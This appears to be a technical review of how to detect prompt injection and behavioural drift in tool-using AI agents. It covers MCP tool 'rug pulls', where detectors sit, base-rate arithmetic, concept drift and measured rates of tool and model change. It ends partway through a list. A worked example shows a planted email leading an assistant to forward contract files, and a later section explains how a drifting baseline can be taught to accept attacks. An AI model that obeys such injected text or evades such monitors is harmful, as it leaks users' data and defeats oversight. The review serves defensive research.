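# Detecting behavioural divergence and prompt injection in AI agents whose tools and capabilities change

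## How agents are hijacked through their tools, and what a detector can see

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may search a mailbox, query a database, run a shell command or move money. Anyone who can write text into a mailbox, web page or database record that the agent reads can plant instructions there, and agents sometimes follow them. Developers and security teams therefore run detectors beside their agents. Some detectors compare the agent's behaviour with a stored record of what is normal. Others check each action against the user's request, or scan incoming text for planted instructions. Detection is harder because agents change. They gain tools, vendors replace the underlying model and people rewrite the instruction files, so a month-old record of normal behaviour may describe a rather different agent from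 the one now running.

### The agent loop and the email that takes it over

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a memory, tools and an environment. It splits the tools into retrieval tools, which fetch information, and execution tools, which change something. When the user sends a request, the model responds with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Ordinary software runs the call and appends the result, the tool output, to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces another call or a final reply. The ordered record of calls and outputs in one session is its trace.

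A user might ask an assistant with access to their mailbox and file storage to summarise today's email. The assistant calls the mail-search tool, which returns six messages. One is from a stranger and contains, among ordinary sentences, an instruction to forward the user's contract files to an outside address. The assistant should ignore the instruction or mention that it looks odd. If it follows the instruction instead, it calls the file-search tool, then the send-mail tool with the files attached, and then writes a decent summary, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

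This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads through a tool, in order to redirect it. (In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of the user's own prompt.) *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea, and its list of threats already included personal assistants that read emails containing instructions, access personal data and send mail accordingly. A session in which the agent acts on injected instructions is a hijacked run. If the stranger's email arrives and the assistant ignores it, the session was attacked but not hijacked. Some detectors try to find attacks, while others try to find hijacked runs.

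A model can't reliably ignore instructions that arrive in an email, because it receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Developers label parts of that sequence as user text or tool text and train models to give tool text less authority. This helps, but nothing guarantees that the model will respect the labels. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token from everything so far. Position in the text is therefore not enough to tell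 instructions from data, as Liu (2026) also notes in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking more from how a passage sounds than from its label.

David C concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, and advises them to limit what the agent can do, know what normal functioning looks like, and log tool use. Only the detection part of this advice depends on "normal" having a stable meaning.

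### Where the tools and instructions come from

Developers can write an agent's tools themselves, but many tools now come from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents find and call tools offered by separate servers. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and by July 2026 its main developer kits had close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

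A client inside the host application (the email assistant, say) requests a server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name and a tool description, which consists of a plain-language explanation and a schema that defines the arguments. The host passes these to the model, the model picks a tool, the client sends the call and the server returns the output. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, stress that the model chooses tools based on the free-text explanation, which the protocol does not validate. A malicious server can therefore plant instructions in that text before any email arrives.

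The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), states that a server's tool set may change over time, and that a server which offers change notifications should send one to subscribed clients when the list changes. But a server that alters the code behind a tool and keeps the same entry has no list change to announce. Shen and colleagues list the malicious version of this as a threat called a "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after someone has approved it. Servers can also attach annotations such as "read-only" to a tool, but the specification requires clients to distrust these unless they trust the server. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers explained in a March post on annotations, a server can claim that a tool is read-only and still delete the user's files.

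Agents also gain capabilities from skill files, which are text files of instructions that people can edit over time. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a format in which each skill is a folder with a main file called SKILL.md, and the folder may also hold other documents and scripts. The agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, and reads the rest only when a task seems to call for it. Skill files are awkward for a detector because they are supposed to change what the agent does. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct the agent to send data out, and also hopes that agents will one day create and edit skills on their own.

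### Four places to look

A detector can examine the incoming text, the action the agent is about to take, the finished trace, or the tool itself. Each gives a quite different view of the stranger's email.

The earliest point at which a detector can act is when text comes in. A detector here, often a small classifier, screens each tool output before the model reads it. In the example, it receives the message containing the planted instruction and can drop it before any harm occurs. But it has no information about what the agent would have done with the message, and usually none about what the user wanted. The user's wishes matter because honest email is full of instructions ("please send me the signed contract by Friday"), and sometimes the user wants the agent to act on them. AgentDyn, a test environment that *StepGuard* (2026) uses to evaluate a detector, includes helpful third-party instructions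 partly for this reason. Classifiers can also flag text that contains no instruction. Liu ran a detector called PIGuard on a password tool's output, "Password updated.", and PIGuard gave it the maximum injection score of 1.00. A deployment that drops flagged outputs would have failed a harmless task.

A check on the pending action happens after the model has chosen a call but before the software runs it. The check may be a fixed rule, such as a ban on attachments to unknown addresses, or an action monitor, a language model that judges whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. In the example, a good monitor can easily flag the call, because the user asked for a summary, not for contracts to be sent to a stranger. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reports that AlignmentCheck, a publicly released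 monitor, reads the request, the tool names and the arguments but no tool outputs. Because it never reads the stranger's message, that message has little chance to steer the monitor too. But the monitor also lacks context. If the user had written "deal with whatever is in my inbox", forwarding a file might be right, and the call alone would not show whether it was. An injection that only makes the assistant misreport a message in its summary produces no suspicious call to check.

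Rules that check one call at a time have even less information, because they have no access to the session's history (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). Searching files and sending mail are both ordinary actions, but one following the other reveals the hijack in a session that began with a request for a summary. Checking every call also takes time. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) cites tasks with dozens or hundreds of consecutive calls as a reason to judge the whole session once, just before the agent replies. For the email assistant, that is too late to stop the files from being sent but early enough to tell the user.

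A detector has the fullest view when it reads the finished trace. Abbasi and colleagues treat a trace as a sequence of steps, each with a tool name, its arguments and the output. A detector gives the sequence a score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. In the example, the trace contains the mail search, the stranger's message, the file search and the outgoing attachment. But the audit happens afterwards, so it can help someone investigate and contain a hijack but can't prevent it. It also depends on what the system recorded. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes instructions, retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents among the things a trace can hold, and many detectors read far less than that. Kim and colleagues found that the three coding agents they examined recorded actions for later manual review but had no feature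 for detecting suspicious patterns.

A detector can check the tool itself by comparing its description, schema or code with a previously approved version. In the email example this finds nothing, because the mail tool is genuine and unchanged and the attack is in the data it returned. If the server's owner had instead added the forwarding instruction to the mail tool's description, comparing descriptions would reveal the edit before any session began, but a screen that reads only tool outputs would miss it. If the owner had changed only the server's code, the description would still match, so comparing descriptions would miss the change.

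### Divergence is not attack

Several of these detectors compare new behaviour with a baseline, a stored description of an agent's or tool's normal behaviour. Behavioural divergence is a measurable departure from the baseline, whether harmful or not.

Suppose the baseline for the email assistant comes from a month of summary tasks, in which it searched the mail and replied. An administrator then adds a calendar tool, and the assistant starts checking meeting invitations against the user's diary. Many sessions now contain a call that does not appear in the baseline, so the divergence is large even though there is no attack. This is drift, a change over time in normal behaviour caused by new tools, models, tasks or instructions.

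Suppose the user often asks the assistant to find contracts and forward them to clients. Mail search, file search and send mail are then a familiar sequence, and the hijacked run uses the same tools in the same order, so a baseline that records only tool names will rate it as normal. A baseline that also stores recipients would flag the stranger's address, but it would raise the same alert for every new client. The two cases differ in what the user asked for, which a record of past behaviour does not contain unless someone adds it. Adding detail to a baseline probably catches more attacks but also creates more ways for it to become outdated.

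What changes under a detector is a longer list than the calendar example suggests:

- The tool set. Servers add and remove tools, and users combine tools from several servers in one session. The MCP maintainers note that a mail-search tool is neither safe nor dangerous on its own, because the risk depends on what else the agent can call.
- Tool descriptions. A reworded description can make the model choose a tool more or less often even when the tool does exactly what it did before.
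- Tool behaviour, through ordinary updates or a rug pull.
- The model, and the software around it. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues that held the model fixed across 35 releases of that surrounding software and found that tokens per task rose by over 70%. A baseline of session length would have drifted with no change of model at all.
- Instruction and memory files. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, collected 84,200 skill files from GitHub and found that 83.1% of successive edits came within a week of each other. They kept only files with more than three recorded versions, so the figure describes skills that people actively maintain, not skills in general.
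- Users' tasks. The same assistant may summarise mail in one month and book travel in the next.

Attackers can also tamper with tool descriptions and code, skill files, and memory. A change to any of these may be maintenance or an attack, and detecting the change is not enough to tell which.

### How studies score detectors

Most detector results use one of four measures. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

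Suppose a detector is tested on 100 hijacked and 100 harmless sessions, and flags 80 of the hijacked ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 80%, its false-positive rate is 10% and its precision is 80 out of 90, or 89%. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on the attack rate, which is the share of all sessions that are attacked or hijacked. The 89% therefore holds only where half of all sessions are attacks. The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per tool output or per session. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of tool outputs will stop about 5% of harmless sessions if each session has five outputs and the errors are independent. For agents whose tools change, another useful measure is tool coverage, the share of tool calls in a test whose tool also appeared in the detector's training data. If two calls in ten go to the new calendar tool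 and the detector was trained on all the other tools, coverage is 80%.

Many of the studies use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment that simulates an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and online banking with working tools and made-up data. The first version pairs 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, with attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, to give 629 security cases. Each case plants the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, for example in an email body. Fixed code then checks the state of the simulated world to decide whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. The collection has since grown to over 900 combinations,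 according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), and includes recorded, labelled runs that researchers can use to test trace detectors without running an agent. Within each setting, the tools stay the same from task to task, so a good score on AgentDojo as it ships is evidence about a fixed agent. Researchers who want to study an agent whose tools change have to add the changes themselves.

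## What theory says about rare attacks and a moving normal

Since the 1980s, researchers have built detectors that learn normal behaviour, first for user accounts and later for programs and networks. They faced two problems that also affect agent detectors: attacks are rare compared with harmless activity, and harmless activity keeps changing. The effect of rare attacks can be calculated with arithmetic. Researchers have defined changes in normal behaviour precisely, but have only partly solved the problem of handling them.

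### Precision when attacks are rare

Write π for the attack rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. Out of all sessions, a share πR are attacks that the detector flags, and a share (1 − π)F are harmless sessions that it flags. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If one session in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 sessions contain 100 attacks. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 90 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 harmless sessions. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts are real, so its precision is about 8%. Perfect recall would raise precision to just 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

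The formula is Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson applied to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records belong to an attack. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness much more than missed attacks do.

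Bayes' theorem is proven, but the numbers Axelsson put into it are uncertain. He called two intrusions a day a reasonable assumption, since real figures were hard to get. The claim that staff stop trusting a system when half its alarms are false came from research on power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had tested it in computer security.

The attack rate and the false-positive rate both depend on the unit being counted, a problem that Axelsson also raised. Suppose each session has 20 tool calls and a hijack affects two of them. One attack per 1,000 sessions is then one bad call per 10,000, and a monitor with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate per call has a precision below 1%. AUROC doesn't reflect this low precision because it doesn't depend on the attack rate. Abbasi and colleagues applied the formula to an agent detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and got a precision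 of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate.

### Learning what is normal

Dorothy Denning set out the general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that exploiting a system's weakness involves using the system abnormally. Her detector therefore keeps statistical profiles of normal behaviour, such as how often a user logs in or how much processor time a program takes, and compares new activity with them to find intruders. In one version, the profile is a mean and a standard deviation, and the detector raises an alarm when a measurement is more than d standard deviations from the mean.

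Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that a measurement falls d or more standard deviations from the mean at most 1/d² of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the distribution stays the same. At d = 4, this limits the false-positive rate to 6.25%, a bound far too loose to be useful when attacks are rare. The hypothesis that attacks look abnormal is a claim about attackers, and no theorem supports it.

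Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs instead of users. A running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. Forrest and colleagues found that whole runs vary a lot, but the order of calls within a short stretch hardly varies. Their baseline is therefore a table of which calls follow each call within a short window.

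Their worked example starts from a normal run of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. The method slides a window along the run and, in a table, pairs each call with the calls one, two and three places later. For example, the table shows that "open" can be followed immediately by "read" or "getrlimit". If a new run has "open" instead of "mmap" as its fourth call, four of its pairs are missing from the table, including "open" directly followed by "open". A run of eight calls has 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 22%. The same procedure works on an agent's trace if tool names replace system calls.

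Forrest and colleagues tested this on sendmail, a mail-delivery program. They sent 112 artificial messages designed to cover its normal variations, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the table needed only about 1,500 entries. Other programs, checked against sendmail's table, had mismatch rates of roughly 5% to 32%, while successful attacks on sendmail had rates of 0.3% to about 4%. The attack rates were low, but further normal runs of sendmail gave almost no mismatches.

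Forrest and colleagues stated that the method depends on a program's calls being locally consistent in normal use and on an exploit producing some unusual short sequences. They had good reason to expect consistency, since most program code is static and makes its system calls at fixed places. An agent's model instead chooses each call afresh from the text it is given, so a differently worded request can change the order of calls. They also expected to miss intruders who used someone else's account, because the calls would be ordinary. The table was specific to one software version, configuration and pattern of use, and they wrote that there was "no provision for the definition of self to change over time".

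### Why unusual does not mean malicious

By 2010 researchers had published a lot of work on detecting anomalies in networks, but very little of it was in operational use. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They mainly argue that machine learning is good at finding things that resemble its training examples, while detecting new attacks requires finding things that don't. A spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail, and a new message usually resembles one or the other. An anomaly detector typically learns from normal activity only and has to treat everything else as suspect. That works if the examples cover everything normal, which is the closed world of the title, but new harmless activity appears on real networks all the time.

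Axelsson reviewed an evaluation, commissioned by the US defence research agency DARPA, of detectors that look for known attack patterns. Their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks, without a matching rise in false alarms. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic, so the test included no new harmless activity. A test on AgentDojo could hide false alarms in the same way, because its set of tools is fixed.

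Sommer and Paxson also argue that an alert from an anomaly detector shows only that something differs from the baseline, and a person still has to work out whether it is an attack. For example, in their sendmail experiments, Forrest and colleagues set up a harmless misconfiguration in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other forever. Its mismatch rate was 1.8%, while one of the successful attacks scored 0.3%. Any threshold low enough to catch that attack would also flag the mail loop.

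These arguments come from experience with networks and leave room for exceptions. Sommer and Paxson recommended narrow detectors, each built for a specific threat that its designers understand, and did not reject machine learning. Agents may also be easier to monitor in one respect, because an action monitor can compare each action with the user's request, while a network monitor has no equivalent.

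### Three kinds of drift

Let X be whatever the detector reads about a session, and let Y be the correct label, attack or harmless. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, a review of more than 130 publications, define drift as any change over time in the joint distribution P(X, Y). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) separates three cases:

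- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The email assistant's new calendar tool is an example, as long as a session with given contents is as likely to be an attack as it was before.
- Prior probability shift is a change in the attack rate alone. P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Someone sends the same planted email to ten times as many mailboxes, and each hijacked run looks just like the earlier ones.
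- Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, so that P(Y | X) itself changes. A company hires an outside law firm, and sending contracts to an unfamiliar address, which used to indicate a hijack, becomes routine.

A change in the attack rate is the easiest to handle, because it affects only precision. In the earlier example, a rise from one attack per 1,000 sessions to one per 100 lifts precision from 8% to 48% with no change to the detector. If the detector outputs a probability, Bayes' theorem can correct it for the new rate, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions gives a session a 90% chance of being an attack. At a true rate of one in 1,000, the corrected probability is about 0.9%. The correction is exact only if the original probability was accurate and the new attack rate is known, and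 few operators of agents are likely to know it.

Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the right answer for any given session, which is why some researchers call it "virtual drift", as Lu and colleagues note. It can still make a real detector less accurate, because the detector has only learned the right answers in the region where it had data. Sessions with the calendar tool may fall outside that region. *Shift Happens* states formally that a change in the inputs can make a classifier perform worse unless it was already the best possible one.

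Concept shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs, is the hardest kind of shift to handle. One standard remedy for changed inputs is to reweight the training examples to match the new conditions. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains that this fails under concept shift because the weights would depend on the new data's labels, which are not yet available. In the worst case, the distribution of inputs, P(X), does not change at all. Suppose a rug pull makes a file-search tool secretly copy every file to a third party, while its description and outputs stay the same. The traces before and after are identical, so no detector that reads only traces can catch the change, however much data it collects.

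In practice, several things usually change at once. A new payment tool, for example, brings new sequences of calls, probably attracts more attackers, and changes what counts as a suspicious transfer.

### How fast to update the baseline

A detector can adapt to drift by continually updating its baseline. Suppose it keeps the last 30 days of sessions and flags any tool that appears in fewer than 5% of them. If one session in five uses the calendar tool from the day it is added, the tool's share of the stored sessions passes 5% only after seven and a half days. Until then, a fifth of all sessions raise a false alarm. With a four-day window, the false alarms stop after one day. But the rule only counts repetitions, so repeated malicious behaviour can become normal just as quickly. A short window also drops records of infrequent work, so an agent that prepares expense reports once a quarter would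 look new every quarter.

Axelsson noted that an attacker could teach an anomaly detector to accept an intrusion, a known problem with such systems. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a simple detector that measures distance from a running average. They proved bounds showing that a detector with a long memory resists manipulation but adapts poorly, while one with a short memory is easy to shift unless outside constraints limit the attacker. The same trade-off plausibly applies to other detectors, but it has not been proved for them. Having a person confirm each change before it enters the baseline could ease the trade-off, but it would take that person's time.

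A common proposal is to keep the baseline fixed until a statistical test detects a change. In the usual arrangement, described by Lu and colleagues, one window of older data stays fixed while a second slides along with the newest data. The method computes a distance between the two windows, and a test estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. This needs no labels and would detect the calendar tool fairly soon, though always with some delay because the new window has to fill. It can detect only changes in P(X), and only across the whole population, not in a single session. At one attack per 1,000 sessions, a window of 500 sessions contains an average of 0.5 attacks.

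Other methods monitor the detector's error rate. The Drift Detection Method, one of the most cited, starts training a replacement detector when the error rate reaches a warning level and switches to it at a higher level. This method can respond to concept shift, but it needs the correct label for each session soon afterwards. It can also miss failures when attacks are rare. If the detector in the first example stopped catching attacks altogether, its overall error rate would rise only from 1.01% to 1.10%. Lu and colleagues describe a variant that tracks the true and false rates for each class separately, so the large number of normal sessions no longer obscures missed attacks. It still needs labelled attacks, which would arrive about once per 1,000 sessions.

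Some of these methods have proven error bounds. ADWIN, which chooses its own window sizes, has bounds for both false alarms and missed changes. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which in its standard form requires independent observations, but successive sessions with the same user are probably not independent.

A detector can decline to judge individual inputs that look too unlike its training data, instead of tracking the population. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) develops this approach for malware classifiers, using a technique called conformal evaluation. A simple version scores how unusual a new example is compared with known ones. If only four of 999 known harmless sessions are at least as unusual as a new session, the new session's p-value is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%, because it is counted too. A system that declines to judge anything below 1% would pass the session to a person.

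If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the theory guarantees that the system rejects at most 1% of harmless sessions. Drift breaks exchangeability, and the method treats the resulting low p-values as a warning, but the theory doesn't guarantee how many drifting inputs it will catch. After the calendar tool arrives, a fifth of sessions might go to a person for review. A hijacked run that uses only familiar calls would get a high p-value and pass.

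## Measurements of how fast tools, models and agents change

How quickly a baseline has to adapt depends on how often an agent's tools and model change. Most studies that measure this date from 2025 and 2026, and they counted different things over different periods, so their results can't be compared directly. One found that about 3% of servers changed, and another found that more than half of all tools did.

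### The official registry over 89 days

Developers can list their MCP servers in an official public registry. Each record gives the server's name, a short description, its version and how to install or reach it. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 copies of the registry spanning 88.6 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Over that period the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers, and 19,099 different names appeared in it. For each server in each copy, Bharti computed one hash (a short code that changes whenever the text does) of the full record and another of the description alone.

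Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed something in their record and 3.3% changed their description. The 11.9% figure is fairly reliable, because the shares were 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3% in three groups of servers tracked over non-overlapping 30-day periods. After 89 days, the shares were 19.1% and 6.9%, but Bharti could track only servers from the early, much smaller registry for that long.

The daily figures seem to imply much more change than this. On a median day, 1.465% of records changed. If every server had that chance of changing each day, regardless of its past, the share that changed within 30 days would be

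$$1-(1-0.01465)^{30} = 35.8\%$$

which is three times the measured share. The calculation goes wrong because it assumes that each day's changes fall on a random set of servers, when many fall on servers that have already changed. Imagine 100 servers, one of which changes every day while the other 99 never do. The daily rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 26% will have changed after 30 days, but the true figure is 1%. The registry is a milder version of this. Among servers with at least ten intervals of observation, 75.2% never changed, and the busiest 5% made 61% of all changes.

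Bharti tested whether an auditor with limited time could recheck only the servers that change most, by ranking servers on their changes in the first part of the period and seeing which ones changed afterwards. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the already-listed servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10% of all servers whose descriptions changed, including new arrivals. Past changes help predict future ones: 13.8% of servers that rewrote their description in the first half of the period did so again in the second half, against 2.8% of the others. But only 5% of servers had any earlier description change, so the ranking gave little useful information about the rest. It also couldn't include servers that arrived later, which made about half of the description changes. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and also sweeping the whole registry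 regularly.

Bharti also runs a commercial scanner that assesses registry descriptions. Of its 18,543 live verdicts, 747 (4%) referred to text that the registry no longer published. About half of these were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it was reading an old copy of the registry. A baseline built from old logs would also be out of date from the start.

All of these figures concern registry text. The registry description is at most 100 characters long and is separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads, and Bharti never queried the live servers. The panel would therefore miss changes that were only in a tool's code. For example, *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that version 0.22.2 of the database server DBHub lets a call alter the database even in read-only mode, that version 0.22.6 rejects the same call, and that nothing in the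 tool's published format shows the difference. *ProbeID* (2026), which called a set of real tools repeatedly, found seven that had drifted after 22 days with no change in the recorded server versions. Some of the 75% of servers with stable records may therefore have changed what their tools do.

### Why other studies found far more change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the first and latest sets of tools from 515 servers published through npm, a JavaScript package manager. Developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn 22.1%, a total of 54.6%. They also tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth.

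The 54.6% covers each server's whole version history, while Bharti's 11.9% covers 30 days. The 54.6% also includes edits to tools that never appear in the registry. The sample leans towards active projects, since its 515 servers had 9,273 versions, an average of 18 each.

The choice of which servers to count can by itself greatly change the measured rate of change. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the full registry as it stood in August 2026. Among servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address between versions. In 40.6% of these servers at least one change was silent, for example a rewritten description under the same package name, and 4.2% had moved to a different host. But only 8,900 of the 21,643 servers had more than one version, so the 51.1% amounts to about 21% of all servers, which is close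 to Bharti's results.

A registry entry can remain after the server it points to has stopped running. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched the public internet for live MCP servers in July 2026 and found that 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan had disappeared 72 hours later. The servers missing from the registry at the end of Bharti's 89 days amounted to only 0.7% of its final size. The two rates describe different servers, since Padilla's scans probably picked up many short-lived experiments.

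### What tool changes do to an agent

Liu and colleagues also tested how well agents cope with changed tools. Old versions of real servers often no longer run, so the team simulated updates. A language model edited the code of 123 servers in up to five rounds, each time making one of 11 kinds of change seen in the real histories, such as adding a tool or rewording a description. The team instructed it to keep existing functions working. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with both the original and the edited servers, and another model graded their work out of 10.

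After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score had fallen from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77. The weakest models' scores hardly changed because they were already failing most of the tasks. Adding tools and rewording descriptions hurt performance most, while removing tools had little effect. Among the three strongest models, errors in planning and in interpreting tool outputs each rose by roughly 35%, but wrong tool choices and malformed calls did not increase significantly.

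For a detector, changes in the sequence of calls matter more than the scores. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original ticket tool, it searched by city and got every train. An edit then added a few words to the tool's description, mentioning that another tool could look up station codes. As a result, the agent looked up codes first, searched only two stations and gave a worse answer. A baseline of tool sequences would register this as divergence, even though no attacker was involved.

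Liu and colleagues checked their simulation against 50 real past versions of servers, on which GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower than on the current versions. This supports the simulation less than it seems to, because the newer tools gave worse results in the simulation, while the older ones did in this check. Each task probably suited the version it came from. If so, the check shows that agents do worse when tools and tasks don't match, but not that updates make tools harder to use.

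### The model behind the agent

Providers can also change the model while every tool stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. The model behind one general name, deepseek-chat, has changed several times since the name became available in May 2024. None of the nine providers gives outsiders a way to verify that they are using the model the provider evaluated.

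Outsiders therefore have to infer changes from the model's responses. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to do this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider processes other people's requests at the same time, so comparing two single responses is not enough. The method sends the one-letter prompt "x" repeatedly in two periods and asks for one token each time. It averages each token's log probability within each period, and then averages the absolute differences over all n tokens:

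$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose two tokens have averages of −0.5 and −2.0 in the first period and −0.7 and −1.6 in the second. The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so S is 0.3. To judge whether 0.3 is large, the method pools all the responses, splits them at random into two equal groups many times, and recalculates S for each split. If very few random splits give a value that high, the two periods probably differ. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples).

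Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models, every hour for over four months. They replaced the random splits with a stricter rule. The rule flagged a change only if S between two neighbouring windows of 24 responses was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

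The rule flagged 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The team asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one. The rule probably missed smaller changes. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned. A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), avoids this requirement by finding prompts for which several tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a small change in the model can alter the response.

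Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, also needs only the text of responses. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests, drawn from a fixed set of prompts, and converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar numbers. Together these vectors form a fingerprint. For each prompt, the monitor compares the baseline responses X with the new responses Y using the energy distance:

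$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

The first term is twice the average distance between an old response and a new one. The other two are the average distances between two old responses and between two new ones. If nothing has changed, an old and a new response are about as far apart as two old ones, and the total is close to zero. The monitor adds up the distances for all prompts, tests the sum with random splits, as before, and accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints. When the evidence passes a threshold, the monitor declares a change and makes the latest fingerprint its baseline. This is a small case of the updating dilemma, because the new baseline is whatever the provider serves after the change.

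In tests on models that Leshin and colleagues hosted themselves, the monitor detected a change of model, version or serving software, or a reduction in numerical precision, at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in the randomness setting from 0.7 to 0.6. The team then monitored one model, Kimi-K2, as served by several companies. In November 2025, the monitor flagged a change at almost every fingerprint from DeepInfra, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that a flagged change coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed.

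That confirmation is good evidence that the monitor detects real events, but a hardware move may not affect an agent's work. Neither Chauvin nor Leshin and their colleagues measured whether the changes they flagged altered which tools an agent calls.

### Divergence without an attacker

An agent can also depart from its baseline even when its model and tools stay the same. Several researchers call this "drift", though they mostly mean a decline in the agent's behaviour rather than a change in what is normal for it.

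The most elaborate proposal is the Agent Stability Index, from Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, for systems in which several agents work together. It takes the first 20 interactions as its baseline and scores later behaviour on 12 components, each from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable:

- Response consistency has a weight of 0.30. Its components are the similarity of outputs, the stability of reasoning steps and the calibration of confidence.
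- Tool usage has a weight of 0.25 and covers which tools the agents call, in what order and with what arguments.
- Coordination, also weighted 0.25, covers agreement between agents, the efficiency of handovers and whether agents keep to their roles.
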